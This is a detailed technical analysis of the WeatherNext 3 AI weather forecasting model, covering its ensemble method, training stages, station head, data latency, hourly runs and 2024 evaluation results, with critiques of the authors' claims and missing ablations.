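The method comes from Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, the paper behind WeatherNext 2. It relies on normalisation layers, which occur throughout the network. Such a layer takes the list $h$ at one point, subtracts its mean $\mu$, divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$, and then stretches and shifts the result:

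$$h'=\gamma(z)\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta(z).$$

In an ordinary network, the stretch $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ stay the same once training ends. Here they depend on a random vector $z$, which has 32 numbers in the version Alet and colleagues describe. A new $z$ slightly changes how the whole network computes, much as ECMWF varies the physics inside its model. Each $z$ gives a different forecast in a single pass. GenCast gradually refined noise into a forecast, which took 39 passes for every time step.

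To learn the right amount of spread, the network makes two forecasts for each training example, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and compares them with the true value $y$. The fair version of the CRPS for two members is

$$\tfrac12\big(|x_1-y|+|x_2-y|\big)-\tfrac12|x_1-x_2|.$$

This is zero when the truth lies between the two forecasts, and otherwise it is the distance from the truth to the nearer one. With forecasts of 14 and 18 °C, a true value of 17 °C scores 0 and a true value of 20 °C scores 2. The network can't guarantee a score of 0 by always making one forecast very warm and the other very cold, because it draws both at random from the same distribution. If that distribution is too wide, both forecasts will often land far from the truth on the same side.

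This score treats every place and variable separately, so it doesn't directly reward a realistic map. A model could score well at each point and still produce members in which neighbouring towns have unrelated weather. Alet and colleagues think this mostly doesn't happen because the same $z$ applies everywhere. $z$ has only 32 numbers to vary some 87 million output values, so the easiest way to get the spread right at every point may be to make places vary together as they do in real weather.

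They call this explanation speculative, but they have good evidence that the method works. When they cut their model down to GenCast's size, used one network instead of four, and trained it only on single steps, it still beat GenCast on more than 90% of targets. It also generally did better on regional averages and maxima, even though GenCast was trained explicitly on whole maps. However, individual ensemble members can show honeycomb patterns that follow the mesh.

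Overconfidence is another problem, because the network adjusts its spread to the size of its errors on the training data, which are smaller than its errors on new weather. One of Google's two remedies is to train two separate networks from different random starting points, compared with four for WeatherNext 2. If Google splits the ensemble members equally among networks, as Alet and colleagues did, each network supplies 32 of the 64.

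The other remedy is what Rasp and colleagues call epistemic dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's internal units. During training, the two forecasts for an example share the same selection, so the network can't rely on dropout to create its spread. In a live forecast, every member gets its own selection at every step, which adds to the spread learned in training. Rasp and colleagues found this extra spread important for keeping the ensemble wide enough, given the larger model and the smaller number of networks.

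### Starting without some of the inputs

The two satellite-based rainfall products are missing from the inputs when a forecast starts. The running totals of rain and sunlight from ECMWF's system are also missing, because they are zero when a physics forecast begins.

If recent rainfall were always present in training, the network would learn to depend on it and would do badly at the start of a live forecast. Google therefore hides these inputs at random during training:

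| Probability | What the network receives | Where this occurs in a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Nothing | First step |
| 0.02 | Part of the input, as if from one earlier prediction | Second step |
| 0.08 | The full input | Third step onward |

In a 60-step forecast, 58 steps have the full input, so these probabilities are far from the proportions in real use. Rasp and colleagues do not explain the choice. Training most on the first step makes sense, because every later step builds on it. The later training stages also run several steps in a row, which gives the network more training with its own rainfall predictions.

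When a data source does not cover a period, Google always fills the gap with its average value. This applies to the satellite channels before 2016, each rainfall product before it begins, and IMERG after September 2025. Google rescales all inputs to an average of zero, so the network receives a field of zeros. A real satellite image is never all zeros, so the network can learn to tell a missing image from a real one.

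The random hiding imitates the early steps of a forecast, when real images are present, so it probably doesn't hide the satellite channels. The network therefore trains without images mainly on the older years, which drop out of training once it moves to the 0.1° grid. It may perform less well when the live satellite feed fails than when rainfall is missing. If the near-real-time version of PARDIG rainfall arrives soon enough, Google could probably supply it at the start of a forecast without redesigning the network, because the network has already trained on some examples that include PARDIG rainfall.

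### The station head

Google trains the model on weather station data because temperature and humidity can change sharply within a few kilometres near coasts and in mountains. Stations don't sit on a grid, so the station head predicts temperature and dewpoint at any point on the map. This approach follows *Graph Element Networks* (Alet, Jeewajee and colleagues, 2019), which interpolated a network's internal state to the point of interest before converting it into a physical value.

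For a place $s$ and a time $\delta t$ within the six-hour window, the prediction is

$$v(s,\delta t)=\mathrm{MLP}\Big(\mathrm{Interp}\big(\psi(X),s\big)\,\big\|\,m(s,\delta t)\Big).$$

$X$ is the internal state on the 0.1° grid, both before and after processing on the mesh. $\psi$ is a four-layer network that combines information from neighbouring grid points. Interp takes a weighted average of the four points around $s$. The vector $m$ encodes the elevation, whether the place is land or sea, and the time. The symbol $\|$ means that the head joins the two lists end to end, and the MLP, a small general-purpose network, converts the result into a temperature and a dewpoint.

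As an invented example, take a valley floor 1,700 metres up in the Alps, at 03 UTC on a clear, calm January night. These are the four surrounding grid points:

| Grid point | Average terrain height | Gridded temperature forecast | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest | 2,000 m | −6 °C | 0.42 |
| Southeast | 2,200 m | −7 °C | 0.18 |
| Northwest | 2,400 m | −8 °C | 0.28 |
| Northeast | 2,600 m | −9 °C | 0.12 |

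The weights correspond to a place 30% of the way from west to east and 40% of the way from south to north. Ordinary interpolation gives −7.1 °C at an average height of 2,220 metres. The valley floor is 520 metres lower, so the usual correction of 6.5 °C per kilometre raises the forecast to −3.7 °C. But on a night like this, cold air drains into the valley and the thermometer may show −11 °C, in which case the correction has made the forecast worse.

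The station head applies the same four weights to the internal lists instead of the temperatures. Those lists can contain signs of clear sky and light wind, and the height of the surrounding terrain. The head then adds the elevation of 1,700 metres, a flag for land, and a time of −0.5, or halfway back through the 00–06 UTC window. If low-lying stations in the training data were colder than their surroundings on calm, clear nights, the head can lower the temperature here. On a windy afternoon, it can use the same elevation to raise the temperature.

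How well this works depends on the training examples, and Google's quality check excluded the valley readings that differed most from ERA5. The head also receives no direct information about the valley's exact shape or how much sun it gets, so it would produce nearly the same forecast for a narrow gorge and a nearby open basin at the same height.

The live product loses some more detail because Google runs the head on a 0.05° grid, using the average elevation of each cell. A cell is about 5.5 km from north to south, so it may include the slopes as well as the valley floor and average 2,000 metres instead of 1,700. Google could run the head for the exact location, but Rasp and colleagues found that this made only a marginal difference in their tests.

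### How the loss balances the data

The network trains by reducing one number, the loss, which adds up its errors on every kind of target:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_i \lambda_i\;\underset{(s,q)}{\mathrm{avg}}\;\ell_i\big(\hat f_i(s,q),\,f_i^{1,2}(s,q)\big).$$

Here $\hat f_i$ is the true value of target $i$ at place $s$ and time $q$, $f_i^{1,2}$ are the two sampled forecasts, and $\ell_i$ is the two-member CRPS. The loss averages the errors within each target, then multiplies that average by the weight $\lambda_i$.

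The order matters because the datasets differ so much in size. Each hour has about 6.5 million values for a field on the fine grid but only about 24,000 surface readings, including the pseudo-stations, if all three station collections went into training. In a plain sum, an error of 1 °C at every station would count about 1/270 as much as the same error at every grid point. Averaging each dataset first makes the two errors count equally before any weights are applied. The drawback is that a single station reading, including any mistake in it, has far more influence than a single grid value.

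Google chose these weights, which apply after it has rescaled most targets to a similar range:

| Target | Weight |
|---|---|
| Upper-air temperature, wind, humidity and vertical motion | 1.0 each |
| Height of pressure surfaces | 0.2 |
| 2-metre temperature from analysis data | 0.5 |
| Dewpoint, pressure, cloud cover and rainfall from analysis data | 0.05 each |
| Wind components at 10 and 100 metres | 0.025 each |
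| PARDIG rainfall | 0.75 |
| IMERG rainfall | 0.543 |
| Each satellite channel | 0.05 |
| Cyclone existence, strongest wind and lowest pressure | 20 each |
| Station temperature and dewpoint | 1.0 each |

The upper-air weights vary with height. PARDIG's satellite-based rainfall estimates carry 15 times as much weight as rainfall from ECMWF's system, so they have much more influence on what the network learns about rain.

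Scoring each point separately also meant that individual members tended to have too much or too little rain or cloud over the whole globe. Google largely fixed this by adding a second CRPS term for the global average of these variables, with 0.3 times the usual weight. It left this term out for station temperatures because it made the mesh patterns worse.

Rasp and colleagues say that averaging keeps the large grids from overwhelming stations and cyclones. This matters for cyclones, which train with the rest of the network, but hardly for stations, because Google trains the station head separately.

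### The ten training stages

Training starts on a coarse grid, where each step is cheap, and moves to finer grids later. Each training step uses 64 examples.

| Stage | What happens | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1° grids, forecasting 12 hours at a time | 400,000 |
| 2 | 1° grids, forecasting 6 hours at a time | 100,000 |
| 3 | 0.25° grids | 32,000 |
| 4 | New cyclone heads train while the core stays frozen | 5,000 |
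| 5 | Cyclone heads and core train together | 20,000 |
| 6 | Fine grid moves to 0.1° | 8,000 |
| 7 | Sequences of 2 to 7 forecast steps | 9,000 |
| 8 | Station head trains while everything else stays frozen | 12,000 |
| 9 | Sequences of 8 forecast steps, with newer data | 1,000 |
| 10 | Station head trains again while everything else stays frozen | 4,000 |

Training includes satellite images and both rainfall products from the first stage, so they shape the core of the network throughout. But the core trains at 0.1° for only 18,000 of the 591,000 steps (3%), so it learns most of how weather evolves from much coarser maps.

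Stages 7 and 9 train the network on its own imperfect predictions. Alet and colleagues found that without this training, a few forecasts became unstable and ended in unphysical patterns. Eight steps cover only 48 hours, so the network is never trained on a full 15-day forecast.

The core trains on very little of the newest data. Stages 1 to 8 use data through 2022, and only stages 9 and 10 add later years. This lets Google update the model without repeating the compute-intensive early stages. For the live model, however, the core has only 1,000 steps, or 64,000 examples, to learn from data covering 2023 to mid-2026. If Google samples dates evenly from 2016 onward, roughly 2,700 of those examples come from Cycle 50r1, the ECMWF system that now supplies every live forecast. The learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the network, is also 700 times lower than its peak in stage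 1.

In stages 8 and 10, the station readings change only the station head, whose predictions don't feed into the next forecast step. The training is therefore not end-to-end for the stations, although Rasp and colleagues describe it that way. A thermometer in Innsbruck can improve the temperature forecast for Innsbruck and similar places, but not the model's wind and rainfall forecasts or its representation of the wider weather.

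This makes the station head similar to the statistical corrections that forecasters have applied to finished forecasts for decades. The main difference is that the head takes the network's internal state as input, which may contain useful information missing from the published fields. Freezing the core protects it from noisy readings and from the concentration of stations in Europe and North America, but it also limits the head to information the core already keeps for other purposes. Training everything together might have produced better local forecasts or a worse core, but Rasp and colleagues do not report testing this.

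### Computing cost

WeatherNext 3 is larger than its predecessor, with 1,024 numbers instead of 768 in each internal list and 32 transformer layers instead of 24. Alet and colleagues report that each of the predecessor's networks has about 180 million parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. Scaling that up suggests roughly 430 million for each network in WeatherNext 3. Google had to divide the mesh by longitude across several chips to fit the model into memory.

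Each of the two networks took about 6.7 days to train. Together they used 4.8 chip-years on TPUv4 and 8.9 chip-years on TPU7x, two generations of Google's AI chips. The four networks that Alet and colleagues trained used about 5.4 chip-years in total, but on different chips, so the totals aren't directly comparable.

WeatherNext 3 takes about 6.3 minutes on four TPUv5p chips to produce one 15-day ensemble member, or 25 chip-minutes. The earlier model needed just under one minute on one chip of the same type. A full set of 64 members therefore takes about 27 chip-hours. Google runs 24 forecasts a day, of which four cover 15 days and 20 cover 48 hours. If running time is proportional to the number of forecast steps, the daily schedule takes about 180 chip-hours, which would keep seven or eight chips running all day.

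## Data latency and hourly forecasts

Google runs WeatherNext 3 every hour because new satellite images arrive every hour, while ECMWF publishes a new analysis only every six hours. The extra runs give users fresher forecasts for roughly the next two days. The size of this improvement depends on several delays, for which Google's documents give different figures.

### How old the newest analysis is

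ECMWF's standard timetable delivers the analysis of the atmosphere at 06 UTC, for example, at 11:40, when it is 5 hours 40 minutes old. The next analysis, for 12 UTC, comes out at 17:40, by which time the 06 UTC analysis is 11 hours 40 minutes old. Averaged over time, the newest available analysis is 8 hours 40 minutes old. Rasp and colleagues give the range as 6 to 12 hours, which is slightly rounded up.

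The other figures measure different things:

| Delay | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | Rasp and colleagues, diagram of the model | Age of an analysis when Google receives it |
| 6 hours | Google, announcement | "Data lag" of physics-based models, roughly the age of an analysis at publication |
| 6–12 hours | Rasp and colleagues, introduction | Age of the newest analysis at any given moment |
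| 7 hours | Rasp and colleagues, rain test | Assumed time from a forecast's official start until users have it |

The "six-hour lag" in the announcement is therefore the best case.

The 5-hour figure probably reflects early delivery. According to ECMWF's *Minutes matter*, member states and some commercial users get data as soon as the system generates them, while everyone else waits for the scheduled time. When ECMWF announced its early-delivery option in 2024, it estimated an average saving of 15 to 45 minutes, which would bring the 06 UTC analysis forward to between 10:55 and 11:25. WindBorne, a company that flies weather balloons and runs its own AI forecast model, gives a similar time in its *WeatherMesh-5c Release Notes* (2025). It puts the first fields of ECMWF's 12 UTC run at 17:05 with early delivery, or 5 hours 5 minutes after the time they describe.

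An analysis also includes measurements made more than 3 hours after its official time, the limit Rasp and colleagues give, because ECMWF extended that limit in June 2019. Until then, ECMWF computed the 00 UTC analysis from observations made between 21 and 03 UTC and waited until 04 UTC for them to arrive, as Lean, Bonavita and colleagues explain in *Continuous data assimilation for the IFS*. Under the newer method, it starts computing earlier and adds new observations between rounds of the 4D-Var calculation, up to 04:25. NWP SAF's *Use of AMVs in the ECMWF model*, a reference page on how ECMWF uses satellite winds, lists the same 04:25 limit.

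When the 00 UTC analysis comes out at 05:40, its newest measurements are only 1 hour 15 minutes old. Few measurements are this recent, because anything observed at 04:00 has to reach ECMWF within 25 minutes to be included. In an example from Lean and colleagues, the late measurements include reports from aircraft over the North Atlantic, Europe and North America, and data from polar-orbiting satellites that were passing near a ground station. These measurements improve the estimate for 00 UTC, but a forecast model that starts from that estimate still has to simulate the hours since then.

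### What goes into a forecast at 14 UTC

Google's satellite mosaic is ready just under an hour after the time it shows, so at 14 UTC the newest image is from 13 UTC. The network always takes images up to five hours past the official start time. A forecast made at 14 UTC therefore officially starts at 08 UTC and uses the hourly images from 08 through 13 UTC.

WeatherNext 3 also needs analysis fields for 08 UTC, which don't exist. The latest HRES analysis is for 06 UTC, so Google uses the two-hour HRES forecast made from it. The network's other input frame is six hours earlier, at 02 UTC. Its fields likewise come from a two-hour forecast, made from the 00 UTC analysis, and the frame also includes the images from 02 to 07 UTC.

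The first six-hour step then predicts 09 to 14 UTC, which only brings the forecast up to the present. The forecast that users see comes from the later steps.

The images, rather than the analysis, determine how soon Google can start. The 06 UTC forecast needs the 11 UTC image, which arrives just before 12 UTC, at least 15 minutes after the analysis. Rasp and colleagues therefore allow six hours for inputs to arrive. Google could start a little earlier without the last image.

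The images may be newer than the data in the analysis by less than the difference between their official times. By those times, Rasp and colleagues say the images are at least 5 hours more recent, and at 14 UTC the 13 UTC image is 7 hours newer than the 06 UTC analysis. But if that analysis follows the timing Lean and colleagues describe, it contains measurements made as late as 10:25 UTC, only 2 hours 35 minutes before the image.

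The images provide newer data mainly to the forecasts that start between analyses. For the forecast that starts at 06 UTC, the last image is only 35 minutes newer than the last measurements in the analysis. The 11 UTC forecast uses the same analysis but has images up to 16 UTC, so the difference is 5 hours 35 minutes. Even the 06 UTC forecast gains something, because the images cover nearly the whole globe, unlike ECMWF's latest measurements.

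### How hourly starts shorten the forecast

Suppose someone wants to know at 16 UTC whether it will rain at 18 UTC. The operational lead time, counted from when the user can get the forecast, is two hours. The nominal lead time, counted from the forecast's official start time, is much longer.

Rasp and colleagues assume that a forecast reaches users 7 hours after its official start: 6 hours for the inputs and up to 1 hour to run the model and distribute the results. With hourly starts, a user who wants the weather for 18 UTC and checks at 16 UTC gets a 9-hour forecast that started at 09 UTC. If Google started forecasts only at 00, 06, 12 and 18 UTC, the user would get a 12-hour forecast that started at 06 UTC.

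Both forecasts rely on the same 06 UTC analysis, but the later one's images run to 14 UTC instead of 11 UTC. This holds at every hour of the day:

| Time (UTC) | Newest hourly start | Newest six-hourly start | Hours saved | Last image, hourly | Last image, six-hourly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 06 | 06 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| 14 | 07 | 06 | 1 | 12 | 11 |
| 15 | 08 | 06 | 2 | 13 | 11 |
| 16 | 09 | 06 | 3 | 14 | 11 |
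| 17 | 10 | 06 | 4 | 15 | 11 |
| 18 | 11 | 06 | 5 | 16 | 11 |

At 19 UTC the 12 UTC forecast becomes available and the cycle begins again. The average saving is

$$\frac{0+1+2+3+4+5}{6}=2.5\ \text{hours}.$$

Rasp and colleagues describe it as roughly 3 hours.

### The test on hourly rain

To test whether accuracy depends on how often forecasts start, Rasp and colleagues ran the same trained model with starts every hour and every six hours, assuming the 7-hour delay in both cases. They took the rain forecasts from the output head trained on PARDIG and scored the one-hour totals against IMERG using CRPS.

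The hourly version had lower errors than the six-hourly version, especially at short lead times. The gain equaled 2 to 3 hours of lead time, so its eight-hour forecast was about as good as the six-hourly version's five- or six-hour forecast.

This result is close to what we would expect if the network's errors depended only on the number of hours since the start. The two versions are the same network, so starting 2.5 hours later on average would then gain exactly 2.5 hours. The gain could have been smaller, because the in-between starts rely on short HRES forecasts, and any errors in those carry over. Such errors do exist. When Rasp and colleagues scored WeatherNext 3 hour by hour against HRES fields, the error changed abruptly every six hours, where the reference switches from a five-hour HRES forecast to a new analysis. The rain test suggests that starting from these forecasts reduces accuracy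 only slightly. One likely reason is that ECMWF had already used observations from roughly the first four hours of each HRES forecast.

The test measures the benefit of a fresher start. It can't show how much the satellite images improve the forecast, because both versions receive twelve of them. The newer images are the only new observations in the fresher start, so they probably account for much of the gain, but HRES also contributes by simulating the first few hours in place of WeatherNext 3. To separate the two effects, Google would have to train a version without images and start it every hour from the same HRES fields. Rasp and colleagues report no such comparison.

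The test has two smaller limitations. IMERG is one of the model's training targets and is partly based on infrared satellite measurements, so testing against it may show a larger benefit from fresh infrared images than testing against rain gauges would. The test also covers only rain, which changes quickly, so hourly starts may help less with temperature or pressure.

ECMWF's experience gives some independent support for the value of fresh data. Over six months between December 2016 and August 2017, Lean and colleagues tested a change that let in observations made about an hour and a half later, increased the number of observations by about 14%, and added one more round to the 4D-Var calculation. Errors fell by around 2% at day three outside the tropics for most variables, equivalent to 2 to 3 hours of lead time. Part of the improvement came from the extra round of calculation. The added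 data also included many kinds of measurement, whereas WeatherNext 3's extra starts add only images.

### What users get, and when

The forecasts that start at 00, 06, 12 and 18 UTC are the main runs. Google's developer guide lists what the main runs and the 20 in-between runs contain, and Google's timetable gives target times for delivery to its cloud storage:

| | Main runs | In-between runs |
|---|---|---|
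| Official start (UTC) | 00, 06, 12, 18 | All other hours |
| Length | 15 days | 48 hours |
| Surface and station forecasts | Yes | Yes |
| Upper-air fields | Yes | No |
| Six-hour totals of rain and sunlight | Yes | No |
| Delivery after official start | 7 h 45 min | 7 h 10 min |

Delivery typically varies by 15 minutes either way, and sometimes by an hour or more. Google's two query services, BigQuery and Earth Engine, get the data 15 to 25 minutes later than cloud storage.

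Google's *Release notes* (2026) advertise "hourly updates out to 15 days", but only the four main runs each day extend that far. The runs in between cover 48 hours from their official start, and about 7 of those hours have passed by the time a run is released, which leaves just under 41 hours of forecast. A forecast for three days from now therefore changes only when the next main run arrives. The same is true of any forecast of wind or temperature at airliner cruising height, because Google doesn't distribute upper-air fields from the in-between runs, although the network computes them in every run.

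If all 24 daily runs covered 15 days, they would take about 650 chip-hours a day by the earlier estimate. The 48-hour limit reduces that to about 180. It probably makes little difference to users, because observations a few hours newer improve a forecast less at longer range. WindBorne restarts its own model, WeatherMesh-5c, every 20 minutes. It found that errors generally fell from one run to the next as new observations came in, and that the improvement was clearer at short lead times.

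The real timetable also changes the size of the advantage. The 09 UTC run comes out at 16:10, so at 16:00 the newest available run is still the 08 UTC one, and the advantage is 2 hours instead of 3. But main runs take longer to deliver than the test assumed, so the run before each one stays the newest for longer. The 11 UTC run, for example, is the newest from 18:10 until 19:45. Averaged over the day, the newest available WeatherNext 3 run starts 3.0 hours later than the newest available main run. That agrees with Rasp and colleagues' rough figure, though they assumed a flat 7-hour delay.

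The improvement over WeatherNext 2 is smaller. Google delivers WeatherNext 2 to cloud storage 6 hours 50 minutes after its official start, 55 minutes sooner than a main run of WeatherNext 3, because the older model is smaller and doesn't have to wait for the last satellite image. For 55 minutes in every six hours, the newest available WeatherNext 2 forecast has a later official start than the newest from WeatherNext 3. On average, though, WeatherNext 3's newest start is about 2.1 hours later. For upper-air fields and anything more than two days ahead, WeatherNext 3 arrives 55 minutes later than WeatherNext 2, so its advantage there depends on its forecasts being more accurate.

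Under its standard timetable, ECMWF delivers the first day of an ensemble (ENS) forecast within 6 hours 44 minutes of the official start and day 15 after 7 hours 40 minutes, slightly sooner than a WeatherNext 3 main run comes out. But ECMWF's 06 and 18 UTC runs stop at day six, while all four of Google's main runs continue to day 15.

Hourly runs help most when something happens soon after the last image for a main run. Suppose a storm forms at 11:30 UTC. It first appears in the 12 UTC image, which is too late for the 06 UTC run. The 07 UTC run includes that image and comes out at 14:10. With main runs alone, users would wait for the 12 UTC run at 19:45, more than five and a half hours later. Even with hourly runs, the first forecast that includes the storm arrives 2 hours 40 minutes after it forms. That forecast is too late for a brief thunderstorm but still useful for a band of rain that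 lasts all afternoon.

### Earlier global models with hourly forecasts

At least two companies had global weather models that generated forecasts every hour before WeatherNext 3 did. Google DeepMind's product page calls WeatherNext 3 "the first global weather model that generates forecasts every hour of the day", which is therefore wrong as written.

The Weather Company, then part of IBM, launched a physics-based model called GRAF on 14 November 2019. Its *New Modeling System GRAF Offers More Timely and Precise Local Forecasts* (2019) describes GRAF as covering the entire globe and updating every hour, with detail down to 3 km. GRAF's forecasts reached only 12 hours ahead, compared with 48 hours for Google's in-between runs. But Google DeepMind's claim sets no minimum forecast length, and GRAF came nearly seven years earlier.

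The claim doesn't hold for AI models alone either. WindBorne released WeatherMesh-5c on 1 December 2025, nine months before WeatherNext 3. It produces a global 15-day forecast with 24 ensemble members every 20 minutes, using an analysis from WindBorne's own AI system. The next version, described in WindBorne's *WeatherMesh-6*, starts a new forecast every hour, with 128 members. Rasp and colleagues cite WindBorne's June 2026 article about that version.

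A third case may be EPT-2 Rapid Refresh, a global forecast from the company Jua. Insight Commodity, a data reseller, lists it as updating 24 times a day, but the listing is weak evidence and doesn't establish when the service began. The *EPT-2 Technical Report* (2025) also says that in March 2023 Jua launched the first global AI model with "native hourly forecasts". "Hourly" here appears to refer to the time between the values within a forecast, rather than between the start of one forecast and the next. A model can predict the temperature for every hour of the week and still produce a new forecast only four times a day.

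Rasp and colleagues are more careful than the product page. They write that six-hourly starts are typical of "most global weather models" and don't claim to be first. WeatherNext 3's surface forecasts are more detailed than WeatherMesh-6's global forecasts, with hourly values on a 0.1° grid rather than three-hourly values on a 0.25° grid. But all of WeatherMesh-6's hourly runs extend to 15 days, and WindBorne says the delay in its data is about one hour.

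## Tests on 2024: analysis, weather stations and cyclones

Rasp and colleagues tested WeatherNext 3 on all of 2024 against ECMWF's analysis, weather stations it had not trained on, and records of tropical cyclones. They scored rain separately. WeatherNext 3 generally did better than WeatherNext 2. The improvement was small for the upper air and cyclones and large for temperature near the ground.

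### How the tests worked

The tested version was trained on data through the end of 2023, so its training data included no weather from 2024. During development, the team used a version trained only through 2022, which suggests that they tuned the design on 2023 and not on the test year.

The main baseline is a version of WeatherNext 2 whose training data also stops at the end of 2023. For variables that WeatherNext 2 doesn't predict, such as cloud cover and sunlight, the baseline is ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Most of the scores are CRPS averages for forecasts starting at 00 and 12 UTC. Their lead times are measured from the official start, so the scores don't reflect how late each forecast reaches users.

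The first set of tests compares forecasts with the HRES analysis, which WeatherNext 3 also starts from. Both WeatherNext models learned from HRES, so the comparison between them is fairly even, but it can't reveal errors they share with HRES.

ENS is at a slight disadvantage because some of its forecasts came from an archive that stores them at reduced resolution. Rasp and colleagues estimate that this added about 0.02 °C to its CRPS for temperature and 0.02 m/s for wind. Most of the gaps between ENS and WeatherNext 3 are much larger.

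### Scores against analysis

WeatherNext 3 had lower errors than WeatherNext 2 for most upper-air variables, heights and lead times. In the medium range the improvement was roughly 5%, which Rasp and colleagues equate to about six hours of lead time. For example, a WeatherNext 3 forecast for 126 hours ahead is about as good as a WeatherNext 2 forecast for 120 hours. Weather forecasts have historically gained about one day of lead time per decade. At that rate a six-hour gain would take about two and a half years, but WeatherNext 3 came little more than a year after WeatherNext 2. Users gain slightly less than six hours because the main runs of WeatherNext 3 arrive 55 minutes later than those of WeatherNext 2.

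Near the surface, WeatherNext 3 did better than WeatherNext 2 on every variable the two models share, most of all on 2-metre temperature. Some of this advantage comes from its finer grid. Rasp and colleagues scored these fields at 0.1° and interpolated WeatherNext 2's 0.25° forecasts to match, which blurs mountains and coasts. They also scored only the points that the two grids share, every 0.5°, where neither forecast needs interpolation. WeatherNext 3 still did better there, but by less.

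The exception is the six-hour forecast, and occasionally the 12-hour one, where WeatherNext 3 did no better or worse than WeatherNext 2 on some variables. Rasp and colleagues don't know why. They point out that nobody uses a six-hour forecast, since it takes about seven hours to arrive.

Even so, the result casts some doubt on the idea that live images improve the forecast. The first six-hour step has real images for five of its six hours, so any benefit should be easiest to see there. The choice of reference may hide that benefit, because an HRES analysis starts from ECMWF's own short forecast. A model can therefore score well at six hours by imitating HRES, and information in the images that ECMWF did not use does little to improve its score.

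### The humidity gain and the missing experiment

The upper-air gains were particularly large for humidity in the middle and upper troposphere. Rasp and colleagues say this "hints at" the extra information in the satellite images. This is plausible, because two of the 11 channels measure water vapour at roughly those heights, and a general improvement in the model would probably have produced more even gains. In an ECMWF trial by Schröttle and colleagues, denser infrared data from the same kind of satellite also improved humidity forecasts.

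But Google changed many other things at the same time:

| | WeatherNext 2 | WeatherNext 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in each internal list | 768 | 1,024 |
| Transformer layers | 24 | 32 |
| Start of ERA5 training data | 1979 | 1959 |
| Finest analysis grid | 0.25° | 0.1° |
| Separately trained networks | 4 | 2, with epistemic dropout |
| Cloud cover | Not used | Input and target |
| Satellite images | Not used | Input and target |
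| Satellite-based rain and station readings | Not used | Targets |

Several of these could improve humidity forecasts even without live images. For example, moisture often lies in thin, winding bands, so a larger network might improve humidity forecasts more than forecasts of smoother fields such as pressure.

The usual way to settle this is an ablation, which means retraining the model with one component removed. Rasp and colleagues report no version without satellite images. They would need two such versions, because the images are both input and target. A version trained to predict the images without receiving them as input would show how much the live data contribute. A version with no images in either role would show whether learning to predict clouds also helps the network represent moisture internally.

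Google could also run a test with less compute by replacing the live images in the finished model with their average values, as it does for training years before 2016. This would probably exaggerate the images' importance, because the network has learned to depend on them, but it would give a rough upper limit on it. Without any of these tests, the 5% gain is good evidence that the new model as a whole is better, but weak evidence that the satellite images help.

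### Scores at held-out airports

The main station results come from METAR stations at about 250 airports that Google kept out of training. For each airport, Rasp and colleagues interpolated between the surrounding grid points and compared the result with the station's reading.

At short lead times, the station head's CRPS for temperature was up to 30% lower than WeatherNext 2's and up to 40% lower than ENS's. Its CRPS for relative humidity was lower than ENS's by a similar amount. WeatherNext 2 has no humidity score because it doesn't predict dewpoint. For wind speed, the improvement was about 5%.

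Rasp and colleagues followed ECMWF's practice and adjusted the temperature forecasts on the 0.25° and 0.1° grids for the difference in height between the grid cell and the airport. This correction helps the older models in the comparison. At the usual rate of 6.5 °C per kilometre, it raises the forecast by 3.25 °C for an airport 500 metres below the average height of its grid cell.

The correction helped the coarsest forecasts most. Without it, part of the station head's advantage would have come from having ground elevation as an input. Because the head already has that input, the correction made a negligible difference to its forecasts.

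Rasp and colleagues mention no such correction for humidity. Relative humidity depends strongly on temperature, so a forecast for the wrong height can have the wrong relative humidity even when the amount of moisture is right. Some of the 40% improvement over ENS in humidity forecasts may therefore come from differences in height.

The same test allows a cleaner comparison between the two temperature forecasts WeatherNext 3 makes for every airport, one from its 0.1° analysis output and one from the station head. Both come from the same core network and the same starting data, and Google froze the core while it trained the station head. The station head was substantially more accurate, so training on station readings clearly helps, although the head's finer grid and elevation input contribute too. This is the closest the paper comes to an ablation, but it tests the station targets, not the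 satellite inputs.

The wind results suggest the same conclusion, since the model learns wind only from analysis data and its wind forecasts improved by only 5% at airports. But wind readings are noisy, and the noise adds to the measured error of every forecast, so even a much better wind forecast could not cut the error score by 40%.

Some of the station head's advantage in the first hours probably comes from its ensemble spread. The 0.1° analysis forecasts had unusually high errors at airports right after the start and then improved sharply. Rasp and colleagues think this is because the starting analysis doesn't match the thermometer readings, and the ensemble members are still too similar to cover the difference. The station head trains on thermometer readings, so it can learn to allow for this mismatch from the first hour.

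### Comparison with statistical correction

The station head resembles statistical corrections that use past station readings to adjust the average and spread of a finished forecast. *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (2026) says it is common to make these corrections separately for each site and lead time before combining forecasts from several models.

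A widely used method is ensemble model output statistics, or EMOS. For temperature it produces a normal distribution, whose mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ Lakatos (2026), in *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts*, writes as

$$\mu = a + b^2\bar f,\qquad \sigma = c^2 + d^2 S.$$

Here $\bar f$ is the ensemble's average and $S$ is its standard deviation. The forecaster chooses the $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ that give the lowest CRPS over a set of past forecasts and readings. If a station is usually 1.5 °C colder than forecast and the ensemble is usually too narrow, the fit might give $a=-1.5$, $b^2=1$, $c^2=0.8$ and $d^2=1$. An ensemble that averages 6 °C with a spread of 0.5 °C then becomes a forecast of 4.5 °C with a spread of 1.3 °C.

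Even a simple statistical correction can improve forecasts a lot. In *Operational convection-permitting COSMO/ICON ensemble predictions at observation sites (CIENS)* (2025), correcting the raw ensemble with EMOS improved forecasts more than adding further predictors afterwards. Statistical correction also works for AI models. *Statistical post-processing yields accurate probabilistic forecasts from Artificial Intelligence weather models* (2025) describes applying it to ECMWF's AI model as well as to ENS and HRES.

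Rasp and colleagues could therefore have corrected both of their baselines, but they adjusted them only for elevation. They argue that the station head avoids a separate correction stage and can use the network's internal state. The first point is clearly true. To show that using the internal state improves forecasts, they would need to compare the station head with a corrected forecast.

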